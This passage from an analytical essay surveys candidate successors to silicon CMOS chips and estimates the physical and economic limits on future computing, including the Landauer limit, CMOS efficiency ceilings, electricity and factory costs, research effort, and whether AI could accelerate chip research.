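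Flash memory, which chipmakers have stacked for years, shows the same effect in production. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) gives the example of the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix, which went from 238 layers to 321. The number of process steps rose by 30%. Memory per wafer rose by 44%, partly because the cells also fit more tightly side by side. If the cost of a wafer rose in proportion to the number of steps, the cost per bit would fall by about 10%, compared with 31% if the wafer cost had stayed the same.

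Flash memory is a favourable case for stacking because manufacturers can etch holes through many layers at once. SK Hynix seems to be limited to about 120 layers before it has to start another block and repeat the process. Micron reaches a similar density with two blocks instead of SK Hynix's three, which Wong and colleagues expect to be substantially cheaper. By contrast, stacked logic so far shares manufacturing steps between only two levels of transistors.

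Heat is also a problem for logic. If the number of transistors in the same area doubles, each must use half as much energy to keep the heat from increasing. A saving of 15 to 20%, like that of TSMC's A16, would be too small, but IBM's projected 70% saving would be enough if it applied at the same speed.

Stacking whole chips helps by bringing memory closer to the processor. The VLSI Symposium's summary describes a stack of eight memory chips on a logic chip, made by SAIMEMORY, Intel and others, that moves about 0.25 terabits a second per square millimetre. At that rate, a stack covering 800 mm², about the size of the H100, would move 25 terabytes a second, more than seven times as much as the H100. Since memory speed has lagged behind arithmetic speed, this could benefit AI more than another layer of transistors would. However, the prototype's memory array holds only 1.125 gigabytes, compared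 with 80 for the H100.

### Carbon nanotubes and atom-thin sheets

Some candidates would keep the transistor but replace its silicon. As a transistor gets shorter, current leaks through it even when it is off. A thinner channel reduces this leakage by giving the gate better control over the current. Carbon nanotubes are rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometre wide, and two-dimensional materials include single layers of molybdenum disulphide. Both are about as thin as a channel can get. Chips made with these transistors could use existing circuit designs and run existing software, so they would help general computing too.

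A team at Peking University has combined nanotubes with stacking. According to the market research firm TrendForce, the team's inverter worked on supplies as low as 0.2 volts. Its peak gain at 1 volt was 164, meaning that a small change in the input changed the output by up to 164 times as much, which helps keep 0 and 1 distinct. The team also built the basic logic gates, a memory cell and a ring oscillator with five stages, compared with 101 in the silicon version.

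Larger nanotube circuits exist without stacking. *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (Hills et al., 2019) describes a working 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. The H100 has over five million times as many transistors. One of the main obstacles is that roughly a third of the nanotubes made by ordinary methods behave like metal and never switch off. Manufacturers would have to remove nearly all of these, or design around them, and then line up the rest across a whole wafer.

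Researchers are now making transistors from two-dimensional materials in conditions closer to those of a factory. In June 2026 imec, TSMC and ASML presented n-type and p-type transistors on a standard 300-millimetre wafer at a pitch of 50 nanometres, close to that of leading silicon chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Post-silicon era gets closer*, the channels were as short as 28 nanometres and 94% of the transistors worked. The n-type and p-type transistors use different materials, which the team transferred onto the wafer in small pieces.

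This result addresses pitch much better than the other items on the list. Wong and colleagues explain that growing good films can require temperatures above 800°C, while transferring films grown elsewhere damages them and is hard to do at scale. P-type transistors still perform worse than n-type ones. Engineers also lack a reliable way to add the impurities that set a transistor's electrical properties, because the usual method, firing ions into the material, badly damages such a thin sheet.

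TSMC's two-dimensional devices also switch too gradually. In good silicon transistors, lowering the gate voltage by about 60 millivolts cuts the leakage current tenfold, but TSMC's devices needed more than 100 millivolts. Cutting the current by a factor of 100,000 therefore takes 0.3 volts in silicon but at least 0.5 volts in these devices. The energy per switch rises with the square of the voltage, so a circuit that needed the larger voltage swing would use almost three times as much energy. The new material is expected to outperform silicon at lengths where silicon leaks badly, but for now its gradual switching removes much of that benefit.

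### Computing with light

Optical links use light to carry data between chips that compute electronically, and data centres already depend on them. An optical computer instead uses light to do some of the arithmetic. In a typical design, the brightness of each light beam represents a number in one list. The beams pass through components that dim each one according to a number in a second list, and detectors add up the light that gets through. This multiplies and sums many numbers at once, which is most of the computation in a neural network.

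*Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed et al., 2025) reports tests of a photonic processor made by Lightmatter. The processor ran standard neural networks with accuracy close to that of electronic chips, performing 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt. The H100 performs about 1.4 trillion per watt at its full rated power, using a slightly different number format. Coming within a factor of two of a mature product is impressive for a first-generation prototype, but buyers would have no reason to switch.

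Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a sceptical blog post about the future of computing, describes a fundamental difficulty with optical components: they have to be about as large as the wavelength of the light, which makes them 10 to 100 times larger than transistors. But many colours of light can share one component, so a part that costs ten times as much might carry a hundred times as much information. The post considers optics the most promising unconventional approach for that reason. It adds that optical computing start-ups have recently moved into making links.

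Optical processors still rely on electronics for memory and for most steps other than multiplication. If multiplication takes 90% of a program's running time and light makes it instantaneous, the program runs at most ten times faster, before counting the time and energy it takes to convert signals between light and electricity. They would mainly benefit AI and other work dominated by large matrix multiplications.

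### Superconducting and magnetic logic

IBM's superconducting computer of the 1970s and early 1980s stored bits as voltages. Its main descendant, rapid single flux quantum logic, represents them as pulses that each carry the smallest possible unit of magnetic flux. These circuits can switch hundreds of billions of times a second using very little energy, but like IBM's, they need extreme cold.

Ayala and colleagues (2021) built a related 4-bit processor, called MANA, with more than 20,000 superconducting junctions. They estimated that its logic would use about 80 times less energy than 7-nanometre silicon even after counting the refrigeration, so the low energy is believable. Density is a greater problem, because the H100 has about four million times as many transistors as MANA has junctions. A superconducting computer also needs large amounts of fast memory that works in the cold. If engineers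 solved both problems, the technology could run ordinary programs, but only in large installations where many chips share a refrigerator.

A more realistic first use for superconducting logic is controlling quantum computers, many of which already operate at very low temperatures. Even at these temperatures, which suit it best, superconducting logic has to compete with silicon CMOS chips. The VLSI Symposium's summary describes a CMOS chip that corrects quantum errors at four degrees above absolute zero, taking 20.8 nanoseconds per correction.

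Spintronics uses the magnetic direction of electrons, called spin, to store or process information. Magnetic memory keeps its data when the power is off and is already sold commercially. In 2025 researchers from TSMC and several Taiwanese institutions reported a 64-kilobit array that switched in about one nanosecond and should keep its data for more than ten years. The H100's largest on-chip cache holds about 6,000 times as much data as this array.

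Spin-based logic is much further away. Samavedam's slides in *Innovations to Enable Future Logic* place "spin torque majority gates" in imec's research beyond two-dimensional channels. A majority gate outputs the value that most of its inputs have, which could let a circuit use fewer gates. But Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that spin devices might be too slow for rapid processing, and Splitting Infinity doubts that their benefits justify new materials and protection from stray magnetic fields. Spintronics is therefore more likely to help AI and general computing through better memory than through faster arithmetic.

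### Computing inside memory

In-memory computing reduces data movement by doing arithmetic next to the stored numbers or in the memory cells themselves. It can use ordinary digital CMOS. TSMC's 2026 test chip, made with its 2-nanometre process, reached 234 trillion low-precision operations a second per watt, while the whole H100 performs about 3 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt. The comparison favours the test chip because its figure excludes most of what surrounds the arithmetic in a complete processor, and the number formats may differ.

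TSMC also reports a peak of 512 trillion operations a second per square millimetre, but at 1.2 volts instead of the 0.5 volts used for the efficiency record. Since energy rises with the square of the voltage, each operation would need nearly six times as much energy at 1.2 volts. A square millimetre running at full speed would give off roughly 13 watts, about 15 times the average for the H100. This is only an estimate, but a large chip could hardly reach both records at once.

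Analog versions go further. Each memory cell stores a number as its conductance, G, which is how easily it lets current through. Applying a voltage, V, produces a current equal to G times V, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

A grid of analog cells can multiply a whole matrix in one step, but small differences between cells, temperature changes and electrical noise alter the answer. Markov lists scale, reliability and long error-free calculations as the unsolved problems of analog computers, and notes that designers lack good automatic tools for large analog circuits.

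Repeated correction can make analog circuits more accurate. In *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, Zuo and colleagues (2025) used one analog circuit to find an approximate answer and another to refine it. They inverted 16-by-16 matrices with 24-bit precision. Modern language models use matrices with thousands of rows and columns, although many of their calculations need only 8 bits or fewer.

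Wear is another obstacle. EMSNow lists stackable memory transistors from Peking University and Hong Kong that are meant for in-memory computing and survive 10¹⁰ rewrites. A cell rewritten a million times a second would wear out in under three hours, while one rewritten once a second would last over 300 years. Such devices suit the fixed weights of a trained AI model but not the working memory of a general-purpose computer.

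Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely. Their artificial neurons send short pulses and stay inactive the rest of the time, which saves energy when few signals change. Intel's 2024 system Hala Point uses 1,152 digital chips to simulate up to 1.15 billion neurons on at most 2,600 watts. The chips are made with ordinary CMOS technology but compute in a new way. Most current AI models would gain little from this design because they use dense matrix calculations, in which nearly every number matters at every step. Sensors that detect rare events are a better match. An example on EMSNow's list is a circuit from the Korean university KAIST that converts light directly into pulses.

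### Reversible and quantum computing

An ordinary logic gate discards information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three pairs of inputs, so nobody can work out from a 0 which pair went in. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, and can in principle return most of the energy in its signals to the power supply instead of turning it into heat.

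In 2025 the British start-up Vaire Computing reported recovering part of the energy in an arithmetic circuit made from ordinary silicon. MANA, the superconducting processor, similarly changes its signals gradually to avoid wasting energy. Markov describes other superconducting circuits that operate below the Landauer limit, but says they apparently do not scale up.

Reversible chips that use less energy would usually be slower, because a circuit wastes less energy when its voltages change slowly. The owner would therefore have to buy more of them. Splitting Infinity puts energy at 5 to 10% of the cost of a data centre. Even if reversible chips used no energy, they would save at most 10% of that cost, and needing 11% more hardware would cancel the saving. They would be more attractive where power is scarce or where heat prevents designers from stacking more layers. In principle they could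 run any program, so their main limitation is economic.

Quantum computers use qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A quantum algorithm makes the paths to wrong answers cancel out, which works only for problems with a suitable structure. The best-known examples are simulating molecules and breaking some kinds of encryption. Markov notes that quantum computers are no faster at sorting and some other common tasks, so they do not offer faster general-purpose computing.

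Errors are the main obstacle to quantum computing. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2025) reports that researchers at Google spread one protected, or "logical", qubit across 101 physical ones. The logical qubit had an error rate of about 0.14% per cycle, and each cycle took about a microsecond. The rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the code's distance, a measure of its size, rose by two. This was a major result because it showed that adding physical qubits made the logical qubit more reliable.

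By the same figures, reaching one error in a trillion cycles would take about 28 more steps of this kind, which would raise the distance from 7 to 63. A code of distance d needs 2d² − 1 qubits, so a single logical qubit would require nearly 8,000 physical ones. Better physical qubits would greatly reduce this number. But even a perfect logical qubit with the same cycle time could perform at most about a million steps a second, so a quantum computer could beat a GPU only on problems it can solve in vastly fewer steps. The cold CMOS chip described above handles codes only up to distance 21, and its measured logical error rate was about two in a million.

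### What happened to the candidates of 2008?

Sandberg and Bostrom listed several technologies that might replace semiconductors, calling the question conjectural but the subject of intense research. The table shows what has become of each technology. It lists spintronics separately, although they mentioned it under quantum-dot cellular automata.

| Candidate | Mechanism | Obstacle named in 2008 | Position in 2026 |
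|---|---|---|---|
| Y-branch switches | Steer electrons into one of two branches | None specific | Laboratory devices |
| Rapid single flux quantum logic | Superconducting pulses | Very low temperatures | Small processors and specialised circuits |
| Optical computing | Light carries and processes signals | Suitable components; power over short distances | AI prototypes; optical links in wide use |
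| Quantum-dot cellular automata | Neighbouring charges push each other into patterns | Temperature resistance | Small laboratory circuits |
| Spintronics | Magnetic direction | Speed | Memory on sale; logic in research |
| Helical logic | Electrons move along spiral paths | Low temperatures and speed | Theoretical design |
| Molecular electronics | Molecule-sized transistors, including nanotubes | None specific | 14,000-transistor processor; stacked test circuits |
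| Intramolecular electronics | Switching inside one molecule | Extremely precise assembly | Experiments on single molecules |
| Rod logic | Nanoscale rods block or release each other | Molecular nanotechnology | Designs and simulations |

None of the candidates has become the main processor in a commercial computer. Magnetic memory and optical links have reached the market, but both work alongside CMOS. Among the rest, nanotubes have probably advanced the most as a possible replacement for silicon. The candidates that depended on building things molecule by molecule have made little progress because the technology to manufacture them still does not exist.

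Lists of candidates also change quickly. In *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing* (2017), Ungerer, Carpenter and colleagues looked ahead to supercomputers of 2023 to 2030. Their examples included chip stacking, new kinds of memory, neuromorphic and quantum computing, graphene and diamond transistors, optics, and nanotubes. Only the last two were also among the main candidates of 2008. The two lists had somewhat different purposes, but the turnover supports Ungerer and colleagues' view that it was hard to predict which technologies would prevail.

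Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that semiconductors still had a long way to go, and that parallel processing could provide further gains if miniaturisation became difficult. Both statements have held up. The stacked silicon transistor, now the nearest of the new devices to mass production, was not on their list of replacements because it is still CMOS. A forecaster in 2008 could have correctly predicted that progress would continue until 2026 without naming a successor to CMOS, but only because progress did not yet depend on one.

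## What limits would bind any successor?

Forecasters can work out some of what a successor to CMOS could do without knowing what it will be, because a few physical limits apply to every computer. Economic limits also apply, since any successor will need electricity, factories, researchers and customers.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy it takes to erase one bit.

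A simple way to derive the cost is to store the bit in a box that contains one gas molecule at temperature T. A molecule in the left half means 0, and one in the right half means 1. To erase the bit, an operator has to get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started, and can do so by slowly pushing a piston from the right-hand end to the middle. The pressure of a single molecule in a volume V is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The work needed to halve the volume is therefore

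W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

The molecule's average energy depends only on its temperature, which has not changed, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. No other method of erasure can release less heat, because erasure turns two possible states into one. This lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much.

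The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At 300 kelvin (27°C), that is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Markov notes that an experiment confirmed Landauer's principle in 2012. Nvidia's H100 uses about 0.7 trillionths of a joule for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase about 240 million bits at the limit.

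No dependable computer could use all of that room, because random jolts from heat can carry a bit over the energy barrier between 0 and 1 and flip it by accident. The chance of this is about e^(−E/kT) for a barrier of height E. If E is n times the Landauer limit, the chance is 2⁻ⁿ, so a barrier equal to the limit gives a chance of one half. If a tenth of the H100's 80 billion transistors switch in each of its 1.83 billion cycles a second, n has to be about 89 to keep errors down to about one a year. Designers could accept more errors and correct them, but the correction needs extra circuits and energy.

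Cooling the computer does not help either. At 4 kelvin the Landauer limit is 75 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature. Each joule the computer uses therefore requires 75 joules in total, so the minimum energy is the same as at room temperature.

### How much further can CMOS go?

CMOS will run into other problems long before it reaches the Landauer limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated where it will stop. They count two uses of energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

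Energy per operation = Q · N + C · L · W · V²

Q is the energy per transistor switch and N the number of switches per operation. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt. L is the length of each wire, W the number of wires charged per operation, and V the supply voltage. Ho and colleagues chose 4-bit operations, the smallest that AI developers have seriously proposed for training, to get an optimistic ceiling.

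| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch; real chips add control circuits |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | A tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About five times the spacing between gates |
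| Wires per operation | 30 to 3,000 | At least one for each switch |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Chips now use about 0.7 |

They left out leakage, which they expect to stay small in modern transistors, and a brief short circuit during switching that would change the answer by at most a factor of 1.5.

With every input at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, switches and wires each use roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew the inputs at random many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their estimate is lower because a component that uses a lot of energy raises the total more than one that uses little lowers it.

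To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy of a multiplication rises with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the limit becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, so anything from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold is within one standard deviation of the estimate.

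Jonathan Koomey found that computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century, a trend known as Koomey's law. In 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time since 2000 was about 2.6 years. The slowdown reduces the gain over a decade from about 83-fold to 14-fold. For leading AI chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of about two years. The table shows how long each rate would take to use up the remaining gain, starting from the H100's release in 2022.

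| Doubling time | 41-fold gain | 207-fold gain | 1,040-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 years | 8 years | 12 years | 16 years |
| 2 years | 11 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 2.6 years | 14 years | 20 years | 26 years |

Under the central estimate, the gains end between 2034 and 2042. They may last longer, because chips since the H100 have improved more slowly than any of these rates. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's B300 of 2025 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100 but has twice the rated power, so it gains only 26% per watt. Google's TPU v7 gains about 70%, while three years of improvement at 40% a year would have given 174%.

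The ceiling may be too high. Its weakest input is probably wire length. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues use, the spacing between gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, but their range goes down to 2.5. If the spacing stays at 38 nanometres and the other inputs keep their middle values, the remaining gain falls from about 200-fold to very roughly 80-fold.

Some candidates to replace CMOS could exceed the ceiling, because Ho and colleagues define CMOS narrowly. Their definition excludes analog and in-memory computing, computing with light or spin, and engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. Stacked silicon transistors still count as CMOS, so stacking would add transistors but remain subject to the same energy limit.

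The Landauer limit gives a rough idea of how much a successor could add. A digital successor that erases information could be at most about 5,700 times as efficient as the H100, or 28 times the central estimate for CMOS. This assumes that it needs only the minimum number of switches, which is 480 for a 16-bit operation, that each switch uses 89 times the Landauer limit, and that its wires use no energy. An analog device could gain more by replacing many switches with one physical process, if the work tolerates its errors.

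### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer could in principle go below the Landauer limit, because the limit applies only to erasure.

A reversible computer can't discard its intermediate results, since that would erase information. Instead, it can run the calculation forwards, copy the answer, and then run the same steps backwards until the intermediate results are gone. A calculation that would normally erase a trillion bits to produce a thousand-bit answer then has to erase only those thousand bits, once the answer is no longer needed. This method takes about twice as many steps, plus enough memory to hold the intermediate results in the meantime.

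A larger cost comes from slowness. When an ordinary circuit charges a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V, it turns ½CV² into heat, however good the wire is. If the circuit instead raises the voltage gradually over a time t, the heat is about

(RC/t) · CV²

where R is the resistance, as long as t is much longer than RC. Taking ten times as long reduces the heat per operation to a tenth, but the owner then needs ten times as many chips. There is also a limit to how slow the circuit can usefully be, because transistors leak current the whole time. Ho and colleagues add that engineers would have to redesign devices substantially so that signals arrive at the right moments.

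Markov is sceptical that reversible logic would save much energy in conventional chips, since their wires and repeaters already use so much of it.

### Loose limits and tight limits

Many published limits are too far beyond what real computers can reach to matter in practice. Markov calls these limits loose, and calls a limit tight if real computers can come close to it. The physicist Seth Lloyd's limits, based on fundamental constants, would let Moore's law continue for 150 years. A similar calculation would allow 600 years, compared with 10 to 20 in the industry's roadmap at the time. Quantum mechanics sets another loose limit, because faster steps require more energy. A step that takes a billionth of a second needs at least about 10⁻²⁵ joules, which is 1/27,000 of the Landauer limit.

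The size of atoms is a fairly loose limit too. Markov puts the densest possible arrangement at about one device per nanometre. The H100's transistors are about 100 nanometres apart on average, so a single layer could hold about 10,000 times as many. But if each switched as often and used as much energy as today's, they would give off 10,000 times as much heat. A designer would therefore reach the energy limits well before the limit set by the size of atoms.

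A limit that looks tight can fail if one of its assumptions doesn't hold. According to a standard rule of optics, light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres should not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Chipmakers used that light for several generations of chips below this size, down to the generation called 14 nanometres. They lit the masks at an angle and deliberately distorted the patterns on them so that the blurred image came out right. The rule was correct for a simple image of a simple mask. Similarly, the Landauer limit applies to erasing information, which reversible computing tries to avoid.

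Markov found few fundamental limits that were reasonably tight. One of them, which Fisher published in 1988, follows from the finite speed of communication between processors. After t steps, a result can depend only on processors within a distance proportional to t. A flat chip has about t² processors within that distance, and each has performed at most t steps, so together they have done at most about t³ operations. In three dimensions the figure is t⁴. Ignoring constant factors, a task that takes a trillion steps on one processor therefore needs at least about 10,000 steps on a flat machine and 1,000 on a three-dimensional one, however many processors the machine has. A machine would get the full benefit of the third dimension only if its number of layers kept growing with the size of the task, so adding just two or three layers would not change the trend.

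No signal can travel faster than light, whether a computer uses light, spin, superconductors or silicon. Light in a vacuum travels 16 centimetres in one cycle of the H100 and takes about 1,800 cycles to cross a data centre 300 metres long. If a successor switched a hundred times faster, a signal would take about 180,000 of its cycles to cross the same building. Faster switches would mostly help work that splits into pieces that seldom exchange data. For other work, a forecast of total operations per second will overstate how much sooner the answer arrives.

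### What if chips were free?

A computer uses electricity even if it cost nothing to buy, so the price of electricity limits how much computing a dollar can buy. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. The number of operations per dollar of electricity is therefore

3.6 × 10⁶ × (operations per joule) / (price per kilowatt-hour)

The table uses 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Ho and colleagues give as the price for American industry in 2023.

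| Hardware | 16-bit operations per joule | Operations per dollar of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| CMOS at its central ceiling | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 10²² |
| Reliable successor that erases bits, with free wires | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10²³ |

These figures cover only the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the GPUs' share of the power at about 40%. A dollar of electricity would therefore buy about half as much computing as the table shows, or a little less.

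Electricity is still a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Electricity could account for nearly all of the running cost, since a gigawatt used continuously for a year would cost $0.88 billion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over five years, running costs would be about 11% of the total cost of building and running the data centre.

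If the chips, servers and buildings became free, the same money would buy about nine times as much computing. Multiplying this by the 207-fold gain in efficiency gives about 2,000-fold, the most that CMOS could improve total operations per dollar at today's electricity price. Uncertainty in the efficiency ceiling puts this limit between about 400-fold and 10,000-fold. Cotra's forecast levels off after a millionfold improvement, and tenfold growth every five years reaches a hundred-millionfold in forty years. Starting in 2026, that growth would pass 2,000-fold in about 2043, and a doubling every 2.5 years would pass it in about 2053. Actual improvement would fall behind both trends sooner, because hardware will never be free.

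Cheaper electricity would raise the cap in proportion, but to allow a millionfold improvement with CMOS, the price of electricity would have to fall to about a fiftieth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Counting 4-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones would also raise the cap, by a factor of 16 under Ho and colleagues' assumption, but each 4-bit operation does less, and developers can make this change only once.

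Reversible computing would soften the cap without removing it. Suppose that a job needs H dollars of hardware and E dollars of electricity at normal speed. Running the hardware s times more slowly multiplies the first cost by s and divides the second by s:

Total cost = H · s + E / s

The total is lowest when s is the square root of E/H, so slowing down saves money only if electricity costs more than hardware. At present it costs much less. If hardware became so cheap that electricity cost 100 times as much, running ten times more slowly would reduce the total from 101 to 20 units. From then on, the lowest total is 2√(HE), so a further 100-fold fall in the price of hardware would make computing only ten times cheaper, which is half the former pace of progress in orders of magnitude.

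### The cost of a factory

Under Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. TSMC's Fab 18, which started production in 2020, cost about $17 billion. World output that year was about $85 trillion, or 5,000 times as much. At 3% annual growth, world output doubles roughly every 25 years, so the cost of a factory gains 1/4 − 1/25 = 0.21 doublings a year on it. Closing a 5,000-fold gap takes 12.3 doublings, or about 58 years. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost a full year of world output by around 2080.

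The trend has to break well before that. The table also gives the year when one factory would cost 1% of world output, and repeats the calculation with growth of 13% a year, the rate the consultancy McKinsey found for 2001 to 2014.

| Growth in the cost of a factory | Reaches 1% of world output | Reaches all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four years | 2047 | 2079 |
| 13% a year | 2061 | 2110 |

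Rock's law is also much less regular than Moore's. Samsung's new factory of 2015 cost about $14 billion. Fab 18 cost only 21% more five years later, whereas under Rock's law it would have cost 2.4 times as much. Two factories for different products are a poor test, but they show that an exact date like 2080 is not very reliable.

A better reply to this calculation is that newer factories also produce more. If a new factory costs twice as much as the last one but makes four times as many transistors, each transistor costs half as much, so a forecaster can't infer the price of computing from the price of the factory alone. Factory output has grown faster than factory costs for decades.

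Building larger factories works only as long as somebody buys everything they make. Suppose that the industry can afford two factories, and that a decade later a factory costs 100 times as much and makes 100 times as many chips. The same budget would then pay for only a fiftieth of a factory. A smaller factory is possible but less efficient, partly because some of its machines can't be scaled down. For example, an EUV machine with a weaker laser would fail to turn the tin into plasma and would make no EUV light. The binding limit is therefore the size of the market, since total spending on chips has to grow at least as fast as the cost of the smallest worthwhile factory.

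For a factory's cost to stay a constant share of world output, it would have to double every 25 years instead of every four. If chip progress depended entirely on that spending, price-performance would double about every 22 years instead of every 3.5. This is an extreme case, because design, software and cheaper packaging also contribute. A successor would avoid this limit only if it needed cheaper factories, and the candidates closest to production all rely on existing factories.

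### More researchers for the same progress

Keeping Moore's law going has required more research as well as more expensive factories. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured this research effort by dividing the main chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year. Each researcher therefore contributed about 6.8% less to the growth rate every year, and the industry had to double its research effort roughly every ten years to maintain the same pace.

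Kurzweil's feedback model leaves out this growing difficulty. If A is the number of transistors on a chip relative to today, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that a constant research effort would give

Growth per year = 0.35 · A^(−0.19)

After forty years, the number of transistors would have risen about 860-fold and would be growing by 9% a year. If the industry instead kept doubling its research effort every decade, the number would rise 1.2 million-fold, but by the end of the forty years the industry would need about 15 times as many researchers as today.

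These figures are for silicon, and a new technology might start with easier problems because fewer people have worked on it, though EUV lithography is a reason not to assume so. The measure also counts only transistors, so it leaves out gains from specialised designs and low-precision arithmetic, which have recently been large. But chip sales pay for most of this research, so in the cycle that Sandberg and Bostrom describe, flat sales would slow the fall in prices just when budgets could no longer compensate.

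### Better chips or more chips?

Higher spending accounts for more than half of the growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold, a smaller share than it does for training compute. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing this by the 1.49-fold annual growth in performance per dollar since 2023 gives 1.68-fold annual growth in spending. On a logarithmic scale, performance per dollar accounts for about 44% of the growth and spending for 56%. These shares are approximate because the periods don't match exactly, and the 90% confidence interval for annual growth in performance per dollar, 36 to 66%, puts its share between a third and 55%.

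Spending by the largest cloud companies supports this division. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that this spending has grown by about 70% a year. The paper uses an older figure of 30% a year for the improvement in chips, which would reduce the chips' share of the growth to a third.

In 2023, nearly all of the growth in computing power came from buying more hardware. Epoch AI reports that the computing power sold was growing about sixfold a year, while performance per dollar was almost flat. Google's chips are a more recent example. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026 and their total computing power doubled, so each chip was about 21% more powerful on average.

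Some of the growth in performance per dollar also comes from how chips are priced rather than from better technology. Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its suppliers, and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia, which includes a large profit. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while Nvidia's much newer GB300 delivers only 2.3 times as much. If buyers moved from Nvidia's chips to ones they designed themselves, or if competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, performance per dollar would rise without any advance in manufacturing, but only until the profit margin was gone.

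The compute used to train individual models has also grown because training runs have become longer. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an earlier Epoch AI analysis that attributed about 40% of the growth to more chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer runs. Runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer whose run took several years would finish behind one who started later with better hardware.

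The leading developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, a combined 20% share would grow to about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total.

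Total spending has limited room to grow. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it kept growing by 70% a year while the world economy grew by 3%, it would pass 10% of world output in about 2031. If spending stayed flat, the computing power sold each year would rise only as fast as performance per dollar. At the recent rate, it would rise 1.49-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, or 54-fold over ten years instead of 9,500-fold. The world's stock of chips would still grow for some years, since new chips would add to the old ones.

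### Could AI do the research?

Judging by Bloom and colleagues' figures, rising difficulty looks like a problem AI could solve. A 15-fold increase in researchers over forty years is hard to achieve with people, who take decades to raise and educate, but running more copies of an AI system requires only more chips. AI already does a good deal of research in other fields. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month.

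However, mathematicians and programmers can check an idea in minutes, while a test wafer can take months to pass through a factory. Chip design is closer to programming, and Markov describes how designers have long relied on software to place components and check circuits. Progress in manufacturing depends more on experiments. More engineers, human or artificial, would probably have brought EUV's light source to full power sooner, but they would still have had to test each idea on a real machine.

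Suppose chip researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, research would go twice as fast. If this were equivalent to doubling research effort, it would offset about ten years of rising difficulty. If thinking took 90% of the time, research would go ten times as fast, which would offset about 34 years. The gain therefore depends less on how clever the AI is than on how many physical tests a new technology needs. AI could also increase the gain by choosing better experiments or replacing some of them with simulations.

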